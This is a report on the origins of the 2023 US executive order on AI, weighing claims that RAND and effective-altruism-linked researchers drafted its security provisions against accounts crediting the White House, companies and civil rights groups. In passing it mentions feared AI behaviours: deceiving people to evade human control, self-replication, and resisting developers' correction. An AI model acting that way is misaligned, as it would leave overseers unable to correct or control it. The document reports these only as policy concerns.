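# The AI Risk Community's Influence on the 2023 US Executive Order on AI

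## The 2023 order and the people concerned with catastrophic AI risk

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of ...", on 30 October 2023. It assigned tasks to more than 50 federal bodies, on subjects ranging from engineers' visas to tenant screening and drug development. It also required companies training the largest AI models to report to the government on their training plans, safety tests and protections against theft. This requirement, and a few nearby provisions on biological weapons, cloud computing and downloadable models, looked much like proposals from a fairly small network of researchers and funders who feared that AI could cause a catastrophe. Journalists and politicians have disagreed ever since about how much of the order that network was responsible for.

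### How an executive order works

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to the president's own departments. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. An order has legal force only where the president uses a power from the Constitution or Congress. A president can therefore tell the Secretary of Commerce to write guidelines, but cannot require AI companies to get a licence unless some law allows it. Any later president can revoke an order, and Congress can cancel one that relies on power it delegated.

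Biden needed a statute to compel reports from private companies. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for the national defence. For the rules on cloud providers, he relied on emergency economic powers. Congress had passed no AI law that would have served better. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the administration used executive power because Congress had failed to agree on AI legislation.

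Executive orders usually follow a process that President Kennedy set out in 1962. Someone in an agency or the White House writes a first draft, either because the president asked for one or because an agency wants a policy that will also bind other agencies. The Office of Management and Budget circulates the draft, and the agencies comment. Richards, citing a commentator who relied on interviews with former officials, reports that an order commonly goes through at least three drafts and three rounds of comments. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then checks that the order is lawful, the White House Staff Secretary makes sure the offices around the president support it, and the president receives the text with a memo on any remaining disagreements. Administrations face no legal penalty for skipping steps, and some have skipped them.

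In ChinaTalk's *AI Executive Order*, a podcast discussion, the policy analyst Vivek Chilukuri described texts like the order as a negotiation between an administration and its parts, in which agencies often plead for flexibility. (His own experience was with legislative language, not executive orders.) Signs of this bargaining are easy to find in the order. The immigration section, for instance, requires the Secretary of State to "consider initiating a rulemaking", but not to make a rule.

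Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, led the effort, according to *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*, an announcement from Common Sense Media, which later hired him. Presidents rarely take part in the wording of executive orders. ABC News' *Obama Helped President Biden Draft AI Executive Order*, published on 3 November 2023, reports a White House official's claim that Biden took part at every stage, though a White House official would be expected to say this. Outsiders have little evidence to check the claim against, because the law requires publication of the signed order but not of the drafts or the comments on them.

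### What the order contained

Biden set out eight principles at the start of the order. AI should be safe and secure. The country should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance equity and civil rights, protect consumers, and protect privacy and civil liberties. The federal government should manage its own use of AI well and hire people who understand it, and the United States should lead abroad. Sections 4 to 11 take up the principles in that order, so most of the provisions relevant to catastrophic risk are in Section 4, which covers safety and security.

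A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists largely of an enormous set of numbers, called *weights*, which determine what it produces. In training, computers repeatedly run the model on huge amounts of data, measure its errors and adjust the weights. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model. They can also train it a little further to remove the developer's safeguards, so both stealing the weights and publishing them freely raise security problems.

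*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often written as FLOP, for floating-point operations. It is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, while nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The order initially set the threshold at 10^26 operations for most models.

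A *foundation model* learns from broad data and can then be used for many purposes. The order's own category, the *dual-use foundation model*, covered large models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. *Red-teaming* is structured testing in which people try to make a system fail or behave dangerously.

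With those terms in hand, the security provisions come to roughly a line each:

- 4.1: The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes guidelines for safe development and red-teaming, and the Energy Department builds tools to test models for weapons-related abilities.
- 4.2(a)–(b): Companies report to the government on dual-use foundation models, and owners of very large computing clusters report those too.
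- 4.2(c)–(d): The Commerce Department proposes know-your-customer rules for cloud providers whose foreign customers train large models.
- 4.3: Regulators assess AI risks to critical infrastructure, and two departments try out AI for finding flaws in government software.
- 4.4(a): The Homeland Security and Defense departments arrange studies of whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, biological ones above all.
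- 4.4(b): The White House science office writes a screening framework for sellers of synthetic DNA, and federally funded laboratories buy only from sellers who follow it.
- 4.5: The Commerce Department reports on ways to label and detect AI-generated content.
- 4.6: The Commerce Department consults the public on powerful models whose weights are widely available.
- 4.7: Agencies review federal data that could help someone build weapons if released.
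- 4.8: White House staff prepare a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI.

Much of Section 4 of the order has nothing to do with catastrophe. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count 27 requirements in the section, including a Treasury report on cybersecurity at banks. The best count for the whole order is *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which lists 150 requirements. Safety standards, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, and weapons of mass destruction combined account for 23 of these, or 15 percent. Recruiting and keeping AI specialists in government alone accounts for 21.

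Even the 15 percent figure overstates the order's attention to catastrophic risk. The reporting duties for models and computing clusters fit on one page of the 36-page official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The text does not contain the words "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophic". It mentions the possibility of humans losing control of an AI system in one clause of the definition above, and again where it requires companies to report any tests for "self-replication or propagation".

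Counting requirements also understates the importance of Section 4. Stanford HAI found that 90 percent of the section's requirements had deadlines, compared with half of those on workers and half of those on privacy. Most of the order bound only officials, but the reporting duty in Section 4 bound private companies. Most of what the order required of anyone outside government is in that section.

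### The AI risk community and its neighbours

In this report, "the AI risk community" means the researchers, funders and officials who work on AI mainly because they think it could cause a catastrophe. The community had no membership list. It overlapped with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, but many AI scientists who worried about catastrophe had no connection with that movement.

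By 2023 the community had a recognisable set of institutions. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety organised public statements. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford, studied how states might regulate the most capable models. The Alignment Research Center tested models for dangerous abilities. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the much older RAND Corporation employed some people worried about catastrophic AI risk, alongside many with ordinary defence or technology interests. RAND's part in drafting the order later drew press attention. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was a major funder in this field, though not the only one. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. People working at organisations it funded did not necessarily all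 share its concerns about AI.

People concerned with catastrophic AI risk mainly feared misuse and loss of control. Misuse meant that a small group might use a capable model to make a pandemic pathogen or take down critical infrastructure. Loss of control meant that an AI system might pursue aims its developers never intended and resist their attempts to correct it. This second fear still sounded exotic to much of Washington. The opening of a WIRED interview with Biden's science adviser, reproduced in the newsletter Ben's Bites, lists among AI's possible downsides "floods of disinformation or even, in the view of some, human extinction".

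Researchers and campaigners who worked on discrimination, labour and privacy had different priorities, and some of them thought talk of extinction distracted from harm that AI was already doing. Labour and civil rights groups also put significant pressure on the White House, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune carried on the day of the signing, and the American Civil Liberties Union was among those that met officials. These groups could read the order very differently from a security specialist. The privacy group EPIC's *What Does Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Actually Say* lists duties on employees' well-being and on police use of AI. Politico, in a passage excerpted in Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023), suggested that the order's length was an attempt to "paper over the growing tension" between rival AI factions.

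The origins of the order's civil rights provisions are unusually well documented. The order cites the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of October 2022 and bases some of its rules for government AI on it. It cites nothing comparable from the AI risk community. This is weak evidence that the community had no influence, since the *Blueprint* was already a government document and executive orders seldom credit think tanks.

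The influence of national security officials is harder to separate from that of the AI risk community, because they often wanted the same things for other reasons. They had long worried about weapons proliferation, foreign hackers and competition with China. The know-your-customer rule for cloud providers, for example, looks like an AI safety proposal, but Harris and Jaikaran trace it to a January 2021 order on malicious cyber activity. The Congressional Research Service likewise places the 2023 order beside existing policy, including a State Department declaration on the military use of AI. It is therefore hard to tell where a clause about biological weapons or cyberattacks came from. A clause about AI systems evading human control is better evidence of the AI risk community's ideas, since few other people in Washington were asking for one.

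### From ChatGPT to the signing

The order came together in under a year:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, takes a laptop into the Oval Office to show him what the new AI can do, as described by Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*. The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
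- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety releases a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign it.
- June 2023: Biden meets civil society advocates in San Francisco, and discusses AI with Barack Obama over lunch.
- 21 July 2023: The White House announces voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies.
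- August 2023: Biden signs a separate order limiting American investment in Chinese AI with military and intelligence uses.
- 26 October 2023: Biden and his aides go over the final text, in a half-hour meeting that lasts 70 minutes.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the order.

Stanford HAI stopped updating its tracker of the order's implementation after President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

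### Ideas, drafting and difference

Arguments about who shaped the order tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

One can look for the sources of the order's ideas by comparing its text with earlier publications. If a research group proposed a reporting duty in the spring and a similar duty appeared in the order in the autumn, the idea was at least available to the drafters. The cloud rule shows the limit of this method, since an idea can have more than one source.

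The evidence about who wrote the order, who commented on drafts and who sent in language from outside is mostly testimony and staffing records. Drafting the text does not by itself show who originated a policy, because an official may write down somebody else's idea, and an outside expert may supply wording for a decision the White House has already made.

The hardest of the three questions is what difference the ideas or the drafting made. This is counterfactual influence, the gap between what happened and what would have happened without a given person or group. Answering the other two questions does not settle it. A researcher could have written a clause word for word and made no difference, if the White House would have got much the same clause from the Energy Department a week later. It is also possible to have had a large effect without ever seeing a draft, by persuading a future official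 years earlier that the problem was real.

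## The case that AI risk researchers supplied the security provisions

Critics of the order have accused the AI risk community of supplying the security provisions, and some effective altruists have proudly said the same. The critics' evidence comes mostly from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that has done security research for the American government for 75 years.

### An accusation and a boast

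Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the accusation in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, on 13 September 2024 (2024). He wrote that RAND apparently had an "outsized role" in drafting the order, particularly Section 4. He claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations that a senior RAND official had given Congress the year before. He also noted that Matheny sat on the trust that oversees the AI company Anthropic, that Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk. Cruz thought the order helped large, established AI companies, so RAND's part in it did not surprise him.

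Parts of the letter are poorly argued. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, which it was not. If anything, the money went the other way. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) mentions a reported $30 million donation from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in 2017. Cruz also spent much of the letter arguing that Section 4 was a plan to control speech, partly because RAND had done separate work on misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security. Section 4 comes closest to that subject in its provisions on labelling and detecting AI-generated content, which mostly call for a report and guidance from officials.

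The accusation is stronger without the claim of censorship. A few people with unusual views about AI held technology jobs in the Biden White House and then moved to RAND. A foundation with similar views gave RAND millions of dollars. When the White House wanted help with an order on AI, RAND staff sent it draft text, and the finished order resembled what the same people had been recommending to Congress. The public learned about the drafts from a reporter after Biden had signed the order. This is a problem even if everyone acted in good faith, because when one small group provides both the experts and the wording, officials may never hear from a well-informed person who disagrees.

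Versions of this complaint have continued since the order ended. Scribner reports that in September 2026 the Trump adviser David Sacks described organisations linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation. The same week, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Both attack the movement's politics in general and add no evidence about who wrote the order.

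In November 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander published *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* on Astral Codex Ten, listing what the movement had achieved in about ten years. The list included helping the Biden administration bring in its AI safety measures, to which he added "probably, I have no secret knowledge". He counted anything that effective altruists had funded or worked on, and he admitted to blurring the line between the movement and general worry about AI.

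RAND's contribution would easily pass Alexander's test if the reports of its drafting are right. But work counts in full under that test even if somebody else might have done it anyway. Alexander also wrote his essay before the reports about RAND appeared. He listed Politico's accusation that effective altruists were taking over Washington as another achievement, so he was partly relying on the movement's critics for evidence of its success. The essay shows how a prominent sympathiser saw the matter, but it provides very little evidence of what happened inside the White House.

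### What RAND staff did

The main account of RAND's drafting is a December 2023 Politico report. Citing it, Cruz wrote that RAND's senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. Within days of the Politico report, a VentureBeat reporter repeated its description of Matheny and Alstott as "well-known effective altruists". The two had worked together at the White House science office and the National Security Council before joining RAND in 2022.

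According to Cruz, Matheny openly admitted days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, which Cruz saw as an attempt to downplay RAND's role. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*, from September 2025, a spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that RAND researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it.

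These statements contradict each other less than they seem to. Cruz claimed that Matheny had admitted RAND helped, not that he had written anything himself, and the head of a large organisation can know about his staff's work without taking part in it. The description of the help became vaguer between 2023 and 2025, changing from recommendations on provisions to expertise and analysis. Neither description confirms or rules out that RAND staff sent the White House whole paragraphs, so the claim about substantial drafts rests on Politico's reporting. Even if that reporting is correct, outsiders cannot tell which sentences of the order came from RAND.

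Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) summarizes a letter in which Cruz made five requests to RAND, including a detailed explanation of its role in the order and a list of meetings. He also asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised the government about it, and gave RAND two weeks to respond. A dated draft from RAND's files would be much better evidence of its role than any comparison of published texts.

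Some people at RAND who worked on AI security apparently had nothing to do with the order. Sella Nevo, who directed a small RAND centre on biological threats and emerging technology, told VentureBeat that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or aware of it. He had just co-written a RAND report on protecting model weights, a subject covered by one of the order's reporting duties. But his co-authors included Alstott and Matheny, and Nevo could speak only for himself and his centre.

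### Alstott's six recommendations against the text

In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations for dealing with the dangers of powerful AI, six weeks before the order was signed. Cruz claimed that these six recommendations were in the order. They compare with the order's text in the Federal Register as follows.

1. Large computing clusters: adopted in part. Alstott wanted a duty to report clusters with, for example, more than 10,000 advanced AI chips. He also wanted these clusters to have adequate cybersecurity, and their operators to check the identity of anyone running a very large computation. Section 4.2 does make owners report a cluster's existence, location and total computing power, though it defines a large cluster by its capacity and networking and not by a number of chips. It sets no security standard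 for clusters. The identity checks shrank to proposed rules about the foreign customers of American cloud providers, where Alstott had wanted checks on everyone.

2. Security at the companies making powerful models: weakened. Alstott wanted these companies to maintain security procedures that would prevent the theft or leaking of their models, and he suggested a threshold of more than 10^26 operations. The order uses the same number. But it only makes companies report what protections they have. A company with bad security could comply by describing its bad security accurately.

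3. Independent assessment of new models: weakened, with its main power absent. Alstott compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. There would be a risk assessment before training, tests during it and a safety review before release, and models that failed "could be held" until the developer had fixed the problem. Answering a senator's question, he spoke of giving a model "a green light or a red light", as the transcript in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) records. Section 4.2 instead makes companies hand over the results of red-teaming. Until official testing guidance existed, this meant the results of whatever tests a company had run on certain named dangers. No outside body had to assess the model, and no official could delay it. The nearest thing to Alstott's idea is in Section 4.4, which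 asks the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of overseeing models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction.

4. A safe harbour for sharing information: absent from Section 4. The idea was that companies and government could tell each other about safety and security problems in their systems, with some protection for those who came forward. Section 4 does set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise the Secretary of Homeland Security, and incident response in critical infrastructure is one of its subjects. But an advisory committee gives a company no protection when it discloses a problem.

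5. Customer checks in gene synthesis: weakened. Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. Alstott wanted them to verify who their customers were, and wanted the same from the makers of laboratory machines that do the job. The screening framework in Section 4.4 includes ways to screen customers, but it only encourages sellers to use them. The order binds federally funded laboratories, as buyers, and puts no duty on the sellers themselves.

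6. Screening of the DNA itself: weakened. Alstott wanted a requirement to check any synthesised fragment above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for its potential to cause disease. The order has no length threshold and again relies on encouragement and funding conditions. It does take up some of the technical work he asked for, since officials have to set criteria for identifying dangerous sequences as knowledge changes, and to develop good practice for managing databases of them.

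Cruz's claim is therefore wrong as he stated it. Section 4 covers five of the six subjects, and the order left out the most forceful part of one of those five. The match is close on the duty to report clusters and the number 10^26. But Alstott mostly recommended that the government require security, checks and screening, while the order required reports about some of these things and encouraged others.

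The weaker wording may reflect the limits of presidential power rather than a rejection of RAND's advice. Alstott was speaking to Congress, which can create legal duties that a president cannot, and the Defense Production Act was probably a safer legal basis for demanding information than for halting a product. Someone who favoured Alstott's rocket-launch model could have written Section 4.2 because it was the most that existing law would allow. This comparison uses only Alstott's public recommendations. His drafts for the White House may have been quite different from what he told the Senate, and might match the order better or worse.

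Section 4 also covers much that Alstott's list does not, such as AI-generated content. Even on biological weapons, which he discussed at length, the order includes a rule he did not propose, a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. His testimony accounts for at most part of the section.

### What Matheny proposed in the spring

Matheny had been giving Congress similar advice since 8 March 2023, almost eight months before the signing, when *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) offered senators eight recommendations. Most have some counterpart in the order, but this is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because several are very broad. He suggested that the government consider creating a regulatory framework for AI, bring in private-sector experts on short appointments and invest more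 in biosecurity. Almost any long order on AI would have touched on these. He also wanted federal purchasing rules to require techniques such as watermarking, which hides a mark in AI-generated content so that others can identify it. Section 4.5 of the order calls for a report that covers watermarking and directs procurement officials to consider changing their rules afterwards.

One of the eight was closer to the order's reporting duties. Matheny wanted the government to treat AI computing hardware as critical infrastructure and to consider tracking where it went and how it was used. The order partly does this by requiring owners to report large clusters, but it does not track individual chips. His proposal to collect much more intelligence on foreign AI developers has no direct equivalent in Section 4, which left military and intelligence matters to a later memorandum.

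Six weeks later, on 19 April, Matheny was far more specific. He told a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee that the government should use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). Section 4.2 of the order uses the same Act to require companies to report on the same three things.

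Matheny's proposals differ from the order in their details. He was advising the Defense Department, while the order gave the job to the Commerce Department. His example thresholds were 1,000 chips for a cluster, 10^27 bit operations for a training run and 100 billion parameters (essentially weights) for a model. His 10^27 figure can't be compared directly with the order's 10^26, because a bit operation is a smaller unit than the operations the order counts. He also wanted cloud companies to check their customers, but through the Defense Department's contracts with those companies.

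Even so, Matheny's testimony is a better match than anything in Alstott's list. Many people in 2023 wanted the government to know more about powerful AI models, but using a Cold War industrial statute to get the information was a much less obvious idea. Matheny had proposed it to senators more than six months before Biden signed the order. Cruz's case would have been stronger if he had based his comparison on this testimony.

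### Which came first

Alstott's testimony could match the order because it influenced the order or because the draft order influenced it. He testified on 19 September, when work on the order was probably well under way, given the usual rounds of drafts and comments. If RAND staff were already helping, Alstott may have been describing ideas already in the draft to the Senate, whether or not he had put them there.

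Alstott's written testimony and the order both set the threshold for training compute at 10^26. Two groups working separately could both decide to set such a threshold, but they would be less likely to choose the same number. The match therefore suggests that Alstott and the drafters were in contact or shared a source, but it does not show who had the number first. Alstott did not give the number in the hearing room, where he described the threshold as several times larger than any existing system.

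Some of his other ideas were already familiar to his audience. In his opening remarks at the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing, before any witness had spoken, Senator Mitt Romney brought up tracking powerful chips and having experts test AI systems before release. Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the session, said she was working on her own framework for safer AI, and wanted all AI hardware eventually restricted to running "fundamentally safe systems". By September, politicians were talking about controls at least as ambitious as anything in Section 4, and the White House could have picked up these ideas in many places.

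The earlier testimony partly resolves the problem of timing. Alstott wrote in a footnote that he was building on Matheny's testimony to Congress, and cited as an example Matheny (2023), *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, from a House hearing on 22 June. Matheny had made his proposal about the Defense Production Act even earlier, in April. The White House is much less likely to have had a draft of the reporting duty in April than in September, so Matheny is less likely to have been echoing one. He could still have got the idea from somebody else, inside or outside government. But the April testimony shows that RAND's president was publicly recommending the central mechanism of Section 4.2 well before the order existed. This counts as influence on ideas even if, as RAND later stated, he had no role in crafting the text.

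### Advice on request

Nevo found the Politico story frustrating. He told VentureBeat that it had a conspiratorial tone, even though RAND had provided research and analysis to policymakers for decades. "It is literally what we do," he said. RAND runs four federally funded research centres, three for the Defense Department and one for the Department of Homeland Security. RAND says its researchers helped with the order because policymakers had asked them to.

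The government also had good reason to ask for help. At the September hearing Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who had moved to the think tank CSIS, told senators that the government, which he and Alstott had both recently left, had been dramatically short of people who understood AI. Romney said he understood about half of the witnesses' recommendations, and perhaps less. An administration that wanted rules for AI training runs within months would have needed outside expertise, and two former White House officials at a long-established defence think tank were an unsurprising choice.

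Critics reply that the public should know who is paying for the advice and what the advisers believe. VentureBeat's reporter, who had first written about protecting model weights without noticing the links to effective altruism, concluded that people's belief systems matter when they are shaping policy. An unnamed policy expert told her publication that people in the field are wrong not to see AI as an area with ideological agendas, as they usually don't. In the Fox News article, a former Defense Department official accused Matheny of deliberately placing people who shared his fears in government and among its contractors. RAND answered that Matheny valued a wide range of views and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

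Alstott's written testimony gives this complaint some support. He mentioned RAND's government centres but did not name Open Philanthropy or any other private funder. In a footnote, RAND says that it discloses who funds its published research, and that testimony is not a research publication.

The advice also involved judgment. Alstott wrote that existing AI models could help non-state groups carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. When Hassan asked him about the danger, he said researchers were still working out how large it was, and that RAND's own experiment was unfinished. Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the same hearing that dangerous biological information was already very easy to get. He thought other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved higher priority than worrying about chatbots. Both men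 supported screening, but they disagreed about how much AI had changed the danger, so an official who consulted only one of them would have heard different priorities depending on which one it was.

Murdick's example also weakens the claim that Open Philanthropy's money bought a single opinion. VentureBeat put the foundation's gifts to his centre at $100 million, several times what it gave RAND in 2023. The critics have a stronger complaint about disclosure. Anyone could have objected to the recommendations that Alstott and Matheny published under their own names, but outsiders had no chance to object to text that RAND staff sent to the White House.

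Nevo also objected that the order's provisions on protecting model weights were already in the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House months before his team's report. This is a good reason to think that the report was not the source of those provisions, but it does not rule out RAND as a source. In April, three months before the White House announced the commitments, Matheny had asked the Defense Department to require strong cybersecurity in its contracts with AI developers, to prevent the theft of large models.

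## The case that the White House and the companies drove the order

The rival account gives most of the weight to Biden's decision to issue an order, which RAND could not make for him, even if it could send the White House draft text. In this account, ChatGPT amazed and frightened people, and after the president saw what it could do, he told his staff to use every power they had. They needed technical help, and RAND's researchers were available, but the White House could have got something similar from the companies or its own departments. Levy writes that it all happened "because ChatGPT had stunned the world". *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (Keegan, 2023) indicates that the public also wanted action, citing surveys in which Americans largely favoured regulating AI.

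This account can explain parts of the order that the one about RAND can't, such as the guidance for landlords. Nobody thinks researchers worried about pandemics and rogue AI were behind that guidance.

### What Biden worried about

Outsiders know about Biden's part mostly from his aides. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, told the Associated Press that Biden had said they couldn't "move at a normal government pace". Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media, and that young people's mental health had suffered as a result. His Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and his science advisory council focused on it at two others. He also questioned executives and campaigners, and heard from scientists about modelling extreme floods and the origins of the universe.

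White House staff were working on AI well before Alstott gave his recommendations to the Senate in September. According to another Associated Press report, carried by Fortune (2023), top officials were meeting on AI two or three times a week by 20 June, while Zients's office prepared a set of government actions.

Bruce Reed, who led the work on the order, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Reed's examples were fake pictures of Biden and his dog, bad poetry, and software that can imitate a voice from a three-second recording. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) places the pictures, along with fake videos of Biden, in a lesson he received in April. According to the Associated Press, Biden made labelling and watermarking a priority because of the possibility of false images and sounds. He also worried about scammers phoning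 older people in a loved one's voice.

Those worries lead fairly directly to Section 4.5, on labelling AI-generated content, but not to the reporting duties in Section 4.2. Reed did recall watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with Biden at Camp David. In the film's opening minutes a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, he "saw plenty more to worry about". The film may have made Biden more receptive to a clause about AI systems evading human control, but it came out in July 2023, about three months after Matheny had proposed making companies report their training runs.

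Biden's speech at the signing is better evidence of how closely he had followed the technical provisions. In the official transcript, the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he says companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used", and share independent test results. The order only made companies report their test results. Biden also didn't mention the compute threshold, the computing clusters or the screening of DNA orders. Speeches simplify, but a president who had worked through Section 4.2 line by line would probably not have described a much stronger rule than the one he was about to sign. More likely, he set the pace and some of the priorities and left this section's details to other people.

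### Obama's part

The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023) says that Obama's and Biden's offices both confirmed Obama's involvement. Obama had noticed the advances in AI in 2022, and Biden urged him to work with the administration. The two spoke by phone in June 2023 and then had lunch. At Biden's request, Obama joined several conversations with Zients, Reed and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. He also talked to company leaders, campaigners, academics and Senator Chuck Schumer, who was running his own meetings on AI in Congress.

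Obama's aides told ABC News that he had helped draft the policy, and Zients called his advice "critical". But both articles describe meetings and phone calls, and neither identifies a provision that Obama wrote or changed. Their sources worked for the two presidents and had an incentive to present the order as a joint success. The evidence that Obama helped draft the order is therefore weaker than the evidence that RAND did, since Cruz's summary of the Politico report at least named a person and a section.

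Obama may have mattered more to the company commitments than to the order itself. The Washington Examiner credits him with a key role in the agreement that encouraged companies to test new models before release, and the order built on that agreement. An official from his office said he had pressed people to consider discrimination and the reliability of information as well as national security. If so, his influence on the order would be easier to find outside the provisions on catastrophic risk.

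### Buchanan's version

Ben Buchanan, who became the White House's special adviser on AI in June 2023, gave a fuller account than Reed or Zients of how the order's safety rules came about. In a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), he said that Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had brought company chiefs to the White House in May 2023 to discuss voluntary commitments. The companies returned in July with promises that included independent red-teaming. The order then used the Defense Production Act so that the government could check that the companies were running the tests and get much more detailed results than they were publishing.

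The guest list shows how seriously the administration took that first meeting. The White House readout (2023) names ten senior officials, including Kamala Harris, Sullivan, Reed and the Secretary of Commerce. The attendees also included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

Buchanan told The Cipher Brief that the administration had two approaches, which helps explain why the order reads like several separate orders. Existing regulators would handle AI in their own fields, such as housing and healthcare, because using AI did not make an illegal act legal. For the most powerful general-purpose systems, the Commerce Department would set testing standards and collect reports from the companies.

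He also said he valued the companies most for their detailed technical understanding of how fast AI was moving and what it could do. This supports the rival account, because the people training the largest models knew more about training them than anyone at a think tank did, so RAND was not the only possible source of expertise.

But Buchanan's sequence explains only part of Section 4.2. To check that companies kept their promises about testing, the government would have needed only test results. The order also required disclosure of who owned large computing clusters and where they were. Matheny had recommended this to senators on 19 April, 15 days before the company chiefs came to the White House.

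Buchanan did not mention RAND in either interview, but neither interviewer asked about it, and an official promoting the president's policy has little reason to bring up outside help with the wording. He singled out only one colleague for work on the order, Elizabeth Kelly, a White House official who later ran the government's new AI Safety Institute.

Buchanan's background makes it hard to separate the White House from the AI risk community. He came from Georgetown, where he had been part of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of the centre's money at the time, according to Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The companies are hard to separate from that community too, since Altman and Amodei signed the statement on extinction less than a month after their White House meeting.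 An idea that reached the order through an official or a chief executive could therefore still have come from people worried about catastrophe.

Some of the administration's interest in AI came before the alarm over ChatGPT. Buchanan said AI had been a priority since 2021. In October 2022 the government restricted exports of advanced chips to China, mainly to slow China's military modernisation and limit its use of AI for repression. Officials were already treating computing hardware as a security matter, so a rule about large clusters would have seemed less strange to them than a few years earlier.

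### Civil rights, labour and consumer groups

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, also from October 2022, set out nonbinding principles for the use of automated systems. At the order's signing, Kamala Harris said that she and Biden had consulted computer scientists, civil rights leaders, legal scholars and business leaders on the *Blueprint* to address predictable threats such as discrimination, loss of privacy and deepfakes. She said the later talks with AI companies were partly meant to get them to commit to its principles.

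Her account of the order's origins is right about much of the order. The order told the Office of Management and Budget to write rules for the government's own use of AI, and Buchanan called those rules a chance to put many of the *Blueprint*'s ideas into practice. The *Blueprint* also called for testing systems before deployment, so officials did not need to get that idea from the AI risk community. But the *Blueprint* was mostly about software that affects people's rights and access to services, such as programs that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It set no threshold for training compute and had no plan for preventing the theft of model weights.

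Campaigners had plenty of access in the summer of 2023. Biden met a group of them in San Francisco on 20 June and told reporters he had "a lot to learn", The Spokesman-Review reported. The group included Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discriminatory AI, and Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's media group.

Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who had co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and was well known as a critic of social media, was also there. He had given a talk in March about AI researchers' fears of human extinction, which made him one of the likelier people at the table to raise the subject. In an NPR interview, KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023), he said that he had concentrated on "truth, trust and democracy" with Biden and that the group had not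 focused on specific regulations. He had discussed those separately with people in the administration, including the White House science office. His example was making companies legally liable for harm done with their models, which a president can't do by executive order.

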